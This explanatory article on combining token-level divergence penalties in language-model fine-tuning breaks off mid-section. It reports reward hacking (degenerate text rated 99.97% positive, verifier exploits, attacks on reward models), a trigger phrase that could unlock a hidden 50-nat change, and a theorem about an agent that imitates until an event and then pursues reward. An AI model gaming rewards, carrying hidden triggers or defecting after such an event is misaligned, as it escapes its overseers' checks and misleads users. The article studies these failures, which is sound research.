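# Combining token-level divergence penalties in fine-tuning: averages, root mean square, quantiles and tail averages

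## Divergence penalties in fine-tuning and the levels at which they are combined

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model, usually to make it more helpful, safer or better at a particular task. Developers often want the model to change in one respect and stay the same in others, so they penalize it for diverging from a fixed copy of the original, called the reference model. This divergence is measured at each of the hundreds or thousands of tokens in a response, but the training algorithm needs a single number. An aggregation rule therefore combines the values, for example by taking their sum, their mean, their maximum or the average of the few largest. The choice of rule determines which changes are penalized heavily and which are hardly penalized.

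A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position in a response it takes the context, meaning the prompt and the tokens already generated, and computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which leaves every token with some probability, however small. Software then draws a token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1,\dots,y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

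$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$, the prefix, stands for the response tokens before position $t$.

### Why the reward needs a penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model, which this literature calls the policy, then trains to produce responses that score well. The trouble is that the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what it saw in training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by training on a modified reward,

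$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy, $\rho$ the original language model and $\beta$ a coefficient that sets the price of moving away. They wanted the penalty to keep some randomness in the output and to hold the policy in the range where $r$ is valid. In their style tasks it had a further job: the human raters judged only style, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

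They also trained the model without the penalty, using a classifier of positive sentiment as the reward. The model continued three unrelated passages of fiction with the same string, which includes "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. When they added a bonus for randomness, the model produced different gibberish.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the penalty at each token, with a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, to limit over-optimization of the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, reports that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026. The book also summarizes a result by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that gives a second reason to monitor the divergence.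 They found that the amount a model forgets about earlier tasks closely tracks its average divergence from the original model, even when that divergence is measured on the new task's data ($R^2 = 0.96$).

If the penalty were the only restriction on the policy, the optimal policy would be $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. For one summarization task, Ziegler and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's samples. At that setting, if one response's reward is a standard deviation higher than another's, the optimal policy multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the penalty still allows very large changes where they raise the reward enough.

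### Measuring the change at one position

Suppose the context ends "Take this tablet with" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Next token | Reference model $q$ | Fine-tuned model $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| water | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| food | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| wine | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The usual measure of the distance between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log ratio of their probabilities:

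$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The three terms are $-0.24$, $0.01$ and $1.02$, which add up to 0.79 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The total is never negative, even though individual terms can be. Putting the reference first gives $\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)$, which is only 0.32 nats because it weights "wine" by 0.01 instead of 0.30.

The order matters because it changes which shifts in probability are penalized most. With the fine-tuned model first, as in RLHF, the divergence is large when fine-tuning gives substantial probability to a token that was very unlikely under the reference model. Putting the reference model first instead gives a large divergence when fine-tuning nearly removes a token that was likely. If the two columns of the table were swapped, so that fine-tuning nearly removed "wine", the divergence would be 0.32 nats in the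 RLHF direction and 0.79 in the other. Writers often call the RLHF direction "reverse" and the other "forward", but they use these names inconsistently, so it is safer to name the model that comes first.

Total variation (TV) is simpler. It is the share of probability mass that must move to turn one distribution into the other, $\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$. It runs from 0 to 1, is the same in both directions, and equals 0.30 in the example. Unlike KL, it does not depend on how unlikely a token was to begin with. If "wine" had instead risen from 0.31 to 0.60 and "water" had fallen from 0.60 to 0.30, TV would still be 0.30, but the KL divergence with the fine-tuned model first would drop from 0.79 to 0.20.

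Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)}.$$

For the table, the inequality gives a bound of 0.63 on a true value of 0.30. For the variant just described, the bound is 0.32. The inequality is useful because TV bounds the change in the probability of any event, so a small KL divergence guarantees that no event has become much more or less likely. But TV never exceeds 1, so the inequality gives no information once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats. A small TV also doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence.

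### From positions to a whole response

Write $d_t$ for the per-token divergence, the distance between the two models' full next-token distributions at position $t$. When that distance is KL, an exact identity, the chain rule, links the per-token values to the divergence between the models' distributions over whole responses. Call those distributions $P$ and $Q$. Both are products over positions, so the log of their ratio is a sum:

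$$\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{Q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Now average both sides over responses from $P$. The left side becomes $\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q)$ by definition. On the right, term $t$ depends only on the tokens up to position $t$, so the later ones drop out of the average. Hold the prefix fixed and average over $y_t$ alone, and the result is exactly $d_t$. Then average over prefixes:

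$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\left[ d_t \right].$$

In a two-token example, the first token is "Yes" or "No", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under the reference model and 0.5 and 0.5 under the fine-tuned one, so $d_1 = 0.51$ nats. The second token is a full stop or an exclamation mark. After "Yes", both models give each mark 0.5, so $d_2 = 0$. After "No", the reference model gives the full stop 0.9 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.1, so $d_2 = 1.76$. The fine-tuned model produces "No" half the time, so the total is $0.51 + 0.5 \times 1.76 = 1.39$ nats. Applying the definition directly to all four responses gives the same total. The largest contribution comes from "No!", whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.45.

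The prefixes have to come from the first model. The reference model outputs "No" only a tenth of the time, so using its prefixes would give $0.51 + 0.1 \times 1.76 = 0.69$, half the true figure. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used prefixes from the unsteered model to measure how far a frozen model's output moves when they add vectors to its internal states. They warn that the result is not the divergence between whole responses.

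Because of the chain rule, the InstructGPT paper can describe a penalty at each token but write its objective with a single log ratio for the whole response. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes the same equivalence, provided that the algorithm does not discount later steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), typical implementations apply the penalty at each token but give the reward only once, at the end of the response. These implementations rarely compute $d_t$ over the full vocabulary. Instead, they take the log ratio for the token the model generated, which equals $d_t$ only on average.

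The identity holds only for KL, and only when the per-token values are summed. For TV, the sum of the expected per-token values is only an upper bound on the divergence between the whole-response distributions. In the yes-or-no example, the sum is 0.80 and the whole-response TV is 0.44. If a maximum or a quantile replaces the sum, the result is no longer the divergence between two distributions over responses.

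Dividing the summed divergence by the response length changes what a limit means. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *TeamTR* that if no response is longer than $T_{\max}$ tokens, a cap of $\bar\delta$ on the expected mean guarantees only that the expected sum stays below $T_{\max}\bar\delta$. A mean of 0.01 nats per token therefore permits a sum of 10 nats over a thousand tokens, which is far too large for Pinsker's inequality to be useful. Ziegler and colleagues also aimed for 10 nats in their sentiment task, but their continuations were 24 tokens long, so the mean was about 0.42 nats per token.

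Summing the penalty over all positions gives each position the same weight, regardless of response length. If each response instead contributes its own mean, a position in a ten-token answer has a hundred times the weight of one in a thousand-token answer.

### The four levels

A training algorithm combines values at four levels, and positions are one of them. A tail measure (a statistic that depends only on the largest values, such as the average of the worst 1%) picks out something different at each level.

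| Level | Values to combine | Usual rule | What a tail measure picks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Log ratios of the candidate tokens at one position | Probability-weighted average, which is KL | Tokens whose probability rose most |
| Positions | The $d_t$ within one response | Sum or mean | The most altered places in the text |
| Responses | Totals for several responses to one prompt | Mean | The samples that strayed furthest |
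| Prompts | Averages for different prompts | Mean | The requests on which the model changed most |

Entesari and colleagues used the usual rules at all four levels. They computed KL over the full vocabulary, summed it over positions, and averaged the sums over sampled responses and then over 100 prompts. The divergence was 47.5 ± 12.9 nats for their own method and 303.9 for an earlier steering method. The 12.9 is the spread across prompts. It doesn't show whether the 47.5 nats are distributed evenly over several hundred tokens in a response or fall mostly on ten of them.

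The word "tail" can therefore mislead unless the level is also stated. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) trains with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of a chosen worst share of the values. The values are the returns of whole responses, each to its own prompt, and the worst share consists largely of the prompts most likely to draw out toxic text. The divergence from the reference model is still an ordinary sum of log ratios over the tokens of each response.

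The level at which divergences are combined can greatly change the result. Suppose there are a thousand responses of a thousand tokens each, and the divergence is 5 nats at a thousand of the million positions and zero at the rest. Those thousand positions could be spread one per response, or they could fill a single response. The mean, quantiles, CVaR and maximum over all million positions are the same in both cases. But if the divergences are first summed within each response, the worst 1% of responses average 5 nats in the first case and 500 in the second.

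### Penalty, constraint or test

The combined number can enter training as a penalty, a constraint or an accept-or-reject test. A penalty subtracts $\beta$ times the number from the reward, so any divergence is permissible if it raises the reward enough to offset the penalty. A constraint requires $D \le \delta$ and does not penalize divergence within that limit. An accept-or-reject test does not change the objective. The developer computes the number after an update or at a checkpoint, then keeps the result, discards it or stops training.

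In practice these shade into one another. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore let $\beta$ rise whenever the measured divergence was above a target and fall whenever it was below, by at most 2% per update. That is a penalty doing the work of a constraint. *TeamTR*, a method for fine-tuning a team of language models one member at a time, has all three. Xie and colleagues state a constraint, implement it as a penalty with an adjustable $\beta$, and allow training to stop early when the estimate nears the limit. (Their limit is a trust region: it measures the distance from the version of the model that generated the latest data, which moves as training proceeds, and not from a fixed reference.)

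The distinction affects the choice of aggregation rule because a penalty works through its gradient, whereas a test uses only the value. The maximum over a thousand positions is a good value to check against a limit, but as a penalty it directly corrects only one position per response at a time.

Suppose fine-tuning barely changes the model's predictions at 999 positions of a response but badly changes them at one. Which combining rule gives a clearly different combined penalty because of that one position, and what does a developer give up by using it?

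## Where fine-tuned models differ from their reference, token by token

After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where researchers have done most of the measuring, the changes in real models are closer to the extreme case of one badly changed position in a thousand than to an even spread of small changes. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, is the fullest study. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores each response, usually by checking the final answer.

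The researchers mainly studied Qwen2.5-32B. They compared this base model, the reference, with two versions fine-tuned using DAPO and SimpleRL. Both methods generate a group of responses to each problem and make the better-scoring ones more likely. DAPO has no penalty for diverging from the reference model, and it lets a single update raise a token's probability further than SimpleRL does. The test problems came from AIME, a hard American school competition. The fine-tuned model generated 32 responses to each problem, and the researchers then computed both models' next-token distributions at every position.

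They measured the distance with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q).$$

Meng and colleagues give three reasons for preferring it to KL. It is the same in both directions. It never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so a few extreme values cannot dominate an average. And it stays finite when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other can produce. That last case arises because they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 70% of the probability, and computed the divergence on these truncated distributions. In the tablet example, truncation leaves the reference model with "water" alone and the fine-tuned model with "water" and "wine". The KL divergence with the fine-tuned model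 first is then infinite, while JS is 0.13. (Without truncation it is 0.10, which happens to be the level above which the researchers call a position high-divergence.)

A bounded measure compresses the tail of large divergences, so a position with a KL divergence of 20 nats looks little worse than one with 5. Truncating the distributions also sets the divergence to exactly zero wherever both models give the same token at least 70% probability. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions, and the changes were still sparse.

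### The measured distribution

After DAPO, more than 83% of positions had a divergence near zero. After SimpleRL, more than 98% did, so the 95th percentile was also near zero. Similar patterns appeared in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and on graduate-level science questions.

On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little towards the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to choosing an approach to the problem, and the late rise to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses were much less regular, with large values scattered throughout.

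The divergence also depends on how uncertain the base model was, usually measured by entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one token has all the probability. Most positions that barely changed had low entropy. SimpleRL's large changes fell mainly where the base model was uncertain, but DAPO also reversed some confident predictions. The token itself was a poor predictor of divergence. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet the two models hardly differed at most of its occurrences.

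Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, gives a rough estimate of how concentrated the differences are in a few tokens. Verma measured how much reinforcement learning had changed the log probability of each of the first 64 tokens in Qwen3-14B's responses to 32 mathematics prompts. The 5% of tokens that changed most accounted for 49.9% of the total change, so their average change was about ten times the overall mean. The size of the change was strongly correlated with entropy (rank correlation 0.95). Part of this correlation is expected, because the log probability of a token that was already nearly certain can barely rise.

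Even at high-divergence positions, the fine-tuned model mostly reordered the base model's leading candidates. Its top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Under DAPO, only about 5% of these top-ranked tokens had a base probability below 0.01. The rest had a base probability of at least 0.01, so their log ratios cannot exceed $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

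### A tighter clip and a longer tail

Both methods clip their updates. Training divides a sampled token's current probability by its probability under the policy that generated the data. Once this ratio passes $1+\epsilon$, the objective gives no further incentive to raise it. The usual $\epsilon$ is 0.2, but DAPO uses 0.28 for increases. To isolate the effect of this change, Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO at both values.

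The tighter clip left more positions with near-zero divergence, as expected. But the positions that did shift diverged more, and the average divergence near the start of the response was also higher, so limiting the typical shift can lengthen the tail of the distribution.

The entropies may explain this. With the tighter clip, the large changes fell mostly where the base model had been uncertain, and the trained model ended up much more certain. Moving from an even choice between two tokens to 80–20 gives a JS divergence of 0.05, while moving to 99–1 gives 0.19. A model that becomes nearly certain at a few such choices will therefore have few shifted positions, but large divergences at them. This evidence comes from one base model, and the clip restricts each update relative to a recent policy, not the total distance from the reference. Still, it is a reason not to judge a limit by its effect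 on the average position.

During a DAPO training run on the same 7B model, the 95th and 99th percentiles of divergence rose faster than the lower ones. The set of high-divergence positions came to resemble the final set only late in the run.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes more positions

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the tokens of example responses. Meng and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-32B with 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This produced many more positions with high divergence than DAPO did, and a higher average divergence along the whole response. The supervised model also promoted more tokens to which the base model gave low probability. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, likewise found much larger KL divergences after supervised training, on both reasoning and other tasks. *SRFT* (2025)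 reports the same contrast for token probabilities in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

A second paper from the Qwen team, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), explains part of the sparsity through the gradient. When training raises $\log \pi(y)$ for a sampled token $y$, the gradient with respect to the scores $z$ is $1-\pi(y)$ for that token and $-\pi(i)$ for every other token $i$. The absolute values add up to $2(1-\pi(y))$. Before weighting by the reward, a token with probability 0.99 therefore contributes 0.02, and one with probability 0.2 contributes 1.6. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text, so most tokens already had high probability and have little effect.

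Supervised fine-tuning has the same gradient, but another author's text contains more tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The difference may therefore come from the text as much as from the algorithm. The comparison on Qwen2.5-32B cannot separate these two causes, because the supervised examples came from a different model.

Earlier work found sparse changes even in models that had undergone supervised tuning. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) compared base models with their aligned versions, which are tuned to follow instructions, and found the same top-ranked tokens at most positions. The tokens that shifted were largely stylistic, including transitional words and safety disclaimers. Alignment mattered more for early tokens, and safety behavior depends heavily on the first few. *Nudging* (2024) found that base and aligned models disagree more often where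 the base model is uncertain. These studies compared token rankings, and a distribution can change considerably without changing its ranking, so their findings don't contradict the denser shifts that Meng and colleagues measured.

### Swapping tokens between the models

Meng and colleagues tested whether these sparse changes were important by mixing the two models during text generation, a procedure they call cross-sampling. In the forward direction, the base model writes the response, but wherever the JS divergence exceeds a threshold, the fine-tuned model picks the next token and the base model continues from that token. In the reverse direction, the fine-tuned model writes the response and the base model picks the tokens at high-divergence positions.

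The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B. The token counts are averages per response and exclude swaps that produced the same token.

| Test and method | Direction | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
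| AIME 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Forward | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Reverse | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | below 4.5% |

Replacing a few dozen of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's, or a few hundred with DAPO's, was enough to recover the whole gain. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 of SimpleRL's tokens did slightly better than SimpleRL. Putting the base model's tokens into the fine-tuned models' outputs removed the gain entirely, although most of those tokens looked reasonable. In a check with DAPO on AIME 2024, replacing the base model's tokens at random positions raised accuracy only slowly.

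No single token was decisive. When the researchers capped the number of swaps and let the main model finish the response alone, accuracy changed gradually as they raised the cap.

If the threshold were zero, forward cross-sampling would amount to ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model, so recovery at some threshold was certain. The informative part is how few tokens it took. Theory alone would not have predicted this. Suppose the threshold $\varepsilon$ applies to KL instead of JS. The mixed model matches the fine-tuned one at every swapped position and differs by at most $\varepsilon$ at the others, so the chain rule gives

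$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{mix}} \parallel P_{\text{tuned}}) \le \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0],$$

where $N_0$ is the number of positions left alone. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and a thousand such positions, the bound is 30 nats, which permits very different behavior. The diffuse drift that remained could have mattered a great deal, but in these experiments it made little difference to accuracy. It might still have affected style or other things that AIME doesn't test.

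The researchers also set the threshold separately for each pair of models and each direction. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 for Qwen2.5-32B, but was only 0.002 for forward swaps with Mistral. So the experiments don't give a fixed level of divergence above which a position becomes important.

### Later tests of the sparsity result

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found that four fine-tuned models differed from their base models in the most likely token at only 1.0 to 4.1% of positions. At those positions, the fine-tuned model's most likely token ranked, on average, about second in the base model. Replacing the base model's token at every disagreement reproduced the fine-tuned accuracy exactly, but this was almost guaranteed, because both models always took their most likely token and the replacements therefore produced the fine-tuned model's own response.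 A second experiment gives better evidence. It used the fine-tuned model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded a threshold, whether or not the two models disagreed. This affected 1.2 to 8.3% of tokens. It matched the fine-tuned accuracy for one pair of models, nearly matched it for another and clearly improved on the base model for the remaining two.

Entropy and divergence are still imprecise ways to find the tokens that matter. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, the Qwen team replaced base-model tokens according to several criteria and counted how many replacements it took to reach the fine-tuned accuracy. The best criterion was a signed one that replaced a token if fine-tuning had sharply lowered its log probability, which took about 10% of tokens. KL divergence took more, and entropy more still. Divergence measures how far the distribution moved, but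 not whether the sampled token became more or less likely.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports even stronger concentration, with a Gini coefficient of 0.936, where 0 means the difference is spread evenly across positions and values near 1 mean that almost all of it falls on a few. But the paper compares a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a separate reasoning model of 8 billion, so its figure also reflects the difference in model size.

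Sparsity also depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) started from GRPO, the algorithm behind SimpleRL, and gave extra weight to tokens in correct responses to which the same model would have given a lower probability if it had seen a solution. On 30 hard problems, this variant had far more positions with a JS divergence above 0.1 than plain GRPO. At those positions, it was more than ten times as likely to promote a token to which the base model had given a probability below 0.001. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, it also scored 27.9% on AIME 2024, against 19.8% for GRPO. A developer therefore cannot assume that useful changes will always be few or confined to the reference model's most likely tokens.

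In the swapping experiments, the positions with the largest divergences accounted for the intended improvement. A large $d_t$ is therefore not by itself a sign of damage, and a rule that penalizes the largest values will also penalize some of the changes the developer wants. How much this reduces the improvement depends on how tight the limit is. But concentrated changes are not always harmless. The fine-tuned checkpoint in which Verma found half the change in 5% of tokens was slightly more accurate on problems like those it had trained on, but its AIME score fell from 0.458 to 0.222 in the mode where the model reasons at length before answering.

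## What an average penalty guarantees and what it hides

The usual penalty sums the per-token divergences, so one position at 5 nats adds as much as a thousand positions at 0.005 nats each. This equal weighting is correct for the distribution over whole responses, even though a developer might expect the single large change to do more harm.

### The guarantee over whole responses

Many small shifts in token probabilities can change whole responses about as much as one large shift. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.7% and the fine-tuned model always chooses it, the divergence at that position is 5 nats. The total is also 5 nats if a response contains a thousand choices between two tokens and fine-tuning shifts each choice from 50–50 to 55–45, because each shift adds 0.005 nats. Someone comparing the two models at any one of these positions would hardly notice a difference,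 but the chance that more than 525 of the thousand choices go to the token that fine-tuning favors rises from about 5% to about 94%.

The general guarantee covers any event defined on a whole response, such as "it contains a phone number" or "a classifier rates it as toxic". If the event has probability $a$ under the reference model and $b$ under the fine-tuned one, then

$$b \log\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[d_t\right].$$

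The left side is the KL divergence between two distributions with only two outcomes, "event" and "no event". Sorting responses into these two groups discards information, which never increases a KL divergence (the data processing inequality). The equality on the right is the chain rule. The developer doesn't have to name the event in advance, so a limit on the sum also covers harms they haven't thought of.

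This guarantee holds for the sum over positions, in expectation over the contexts the model reaches. Dividing that sum by the length weakens the guarantee. The expectation can also hide a large change in a rare context.

### Dilution by length

Because the bound from Xie and colleagues grows with response length, a cap of 0.01 nats on the mean per-token divergence allows a total of 1 nat over 100 tokens but 100 nats over 10,000. A total of 100 nats is enough for twenty positions at 5 nats each. With 100-token responses, the same cap would not allow even one such position in every response.

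A penalty on the mean also rewards padding. If a response has a single 5-nat change in 100 tokens, its mean is 0.05 nats. If the model adds 900 tokens that it predicts exactly as the reference model does, the mean falls to 0.005 nats, although the 5-nat change is still there.

Penalizing the sum removes both problems, but a fixed budget for the sum becomes very tight for long responses. A budget of 10 nats over 10,000 tokens averages only 0.001 nats per token, and small, individually harmless changes can use it up.

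### Dilution by rare contexts

The chain rule weights the divergence in each context by how often the model reaches that context. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that no function of the summed divergence can bound the largest per-token divergence, which the paper's reinforcement learning guarantees depend on.

The proof takes one context, $c^*$, that the policy reaches with probability $p$. The divergence is 1 nat in $c^*$ and zero in every other context. By the chain rule, the sum is exactly $p$, so it goes to zero as $p$ does, while the maximum stays at 1 nat.

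Strictly, this example excludes only bounds that shrink to zero along with the sum. A constant bound of 1 would survive it. To exclude every function, let the divergence in $c^*$ be $K$ nats and its probability $s/K$. The sum is then $s$ for every $K$, but the maximum is $K$, which has no upper limit. (Li and colleagues put the policy that generated the data first in the KL divergence. The argument works equally well with the fine-tuned model first.)

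A small average divergence is accurate as long as contexts appear as often as they did in the data the developer averaged over, because rare contexts then affect few responses. If those frequencies change, the average can mislead. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model by 50 nats on prompts that contain a certain phrase and leaves it unchanged otherwise. If the phrase appears in one training prompt in 100,000, the expected divergence is 0.0005 nats. But a user who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt, and the divergence is then 50 nats every time.

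Summing over positions instead of averaging doesn't help here, because the expectation over prompts and prefixes still dilutes the change. A maximum would reveal the change only if the sample included the phrase.

### How far a rare event can rise

Even when the frequencies stay the same, a rare event can become much more common with only a small KL divergence. The two-outcome formula gives the highest probability an event can reach for a given limit on the summed divergence.

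| Limit on the summed divergence | Event that was 1 in 1,000 | Event that was 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% |

A model can reach these limits exactly, but only by multiplying the probability of every response in the event by $b/a$ and that of every other response by $(1-b)/(1-a)$.

With a divergence of 0.1 nats, a one-in-a-million event can become 12,000 times more likely, reaching a probability of about 1.2%. Raising an event's probability from $a$ to $b$, when $b$ is small but much larger than $a$, requires a divergence of roughly $b\log(b/a)$, which for a given $b$ grows only with the logarithm of the increase. An event that started at one in a billion could therefore still reach about 0.7%. Whether training would use the allowed divergence this way depends on how much reward the rare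 responses receive.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when that reward can be enormous. They write the reward model's score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a response and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than $e^{-kx}$ for every $k>0$ as $x$ grows.

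If scores under the reference model are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target, however high, and any KL limit above zero, there is a policy that stays within the limit and has an average score above the target. To construct it, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above $t$ from its original value, $\bar F(t)$, to $c/t$. The mean rises by about $c$ or more, since every response above the threshold scores more than $t$. The KL cost approaches

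$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)} \;\le\; \frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

In a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold rises.

For example, let the probability of scoring above $x$ be $x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$, and take $c = 10$. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy exceeds the threshold 1% of the time and the average penalty is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the average penalty is 0.0003 nats. The mean score rises by about 15 in both cases. If the probability is $e^{-x}$ instead, the average penalty is about 10 nats at either threshold, and the mean score rises by about 10.

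Kwa and colleagues then extend the result to language models. The new policy multiplies the probability of every response above the threshold by one factor and that of every other response by another, so the divergence between the distributions over whole responses equals the divergence between the score distributions. The failure therefore affects penalties on the sum over positions as well as on the mean. If true quality has a light tail, a KL divergence near zero also keeps average quality near the reference model's. The score can then go to infinity while quality doesn't improve. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

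The penalty works under other conditions. Kwa and colleagues show that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average quality grows without bound as $\beta$ falls. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice, and that the weaker condition of zero average error at every level of quality isn't enough. If errors are large for responses of ordinary quality and absent for very good ones, selecting for high scores mostly selects ordinary responses whose errors happened to raise their scores.

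They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, as did the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring strings found a best score of 2.24, against a base average of 0.33, but Llama's log probability for that string was about −1,340. Producing the string 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They therefore found no sign of the catastrophic case in these reward models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

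Training can also create the heavy tail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with token sequences that need not make sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of scores developed a heavy upper tail. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the attacked model's score kept rising, while the score from a second reward model not used in training rose and then fell. A reward model whose scores are light-tailed on ordinary text may therefore give heavy-tailed scores under a policy trained to exploit its errors.

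Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. In RLVR the reward is often just 0 or 1, so the problem is instead that the checking program sometimes accepts wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so it doesn't guarantee that exploits become rarer or that correct answers become more common. The penalty can even do harm. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with little or no penalty reduced the share of exploits among accepted answers. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty pulled the policy back towards the base model's mix of correct answers and exploits.

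### When the reference model is itself an imitation

So far we have treated the reference model as the standard for acceptable behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A pretrained model only imitates the people who wrote its training text, so a fine-tuned model can stay close to the pretrained model and still behave unlike those people.

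One reason is that KL divergence has no triangle inequality. A good imitator may give a probability of 0.001 to an action that the people it imitates would never take, since its data can't rule the action out. A policy identical to the imitator then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

Their main theorem shows how a reward-seeking agent could exploit this. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that predicts with a weighted mixture of all computer programs, giving shorter programs more weight. For each program that imitates the people well, the mixture also contains a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ first happens, and from then on maximizes reward. Data from before $E$ doesn't change the two programs' relative weights, so if the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the longer program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$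 times the shorter one's weight. Once $E$ happens, the agent can follow the reward-seeking program for the rest of its existence with a total penalty of about $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats.

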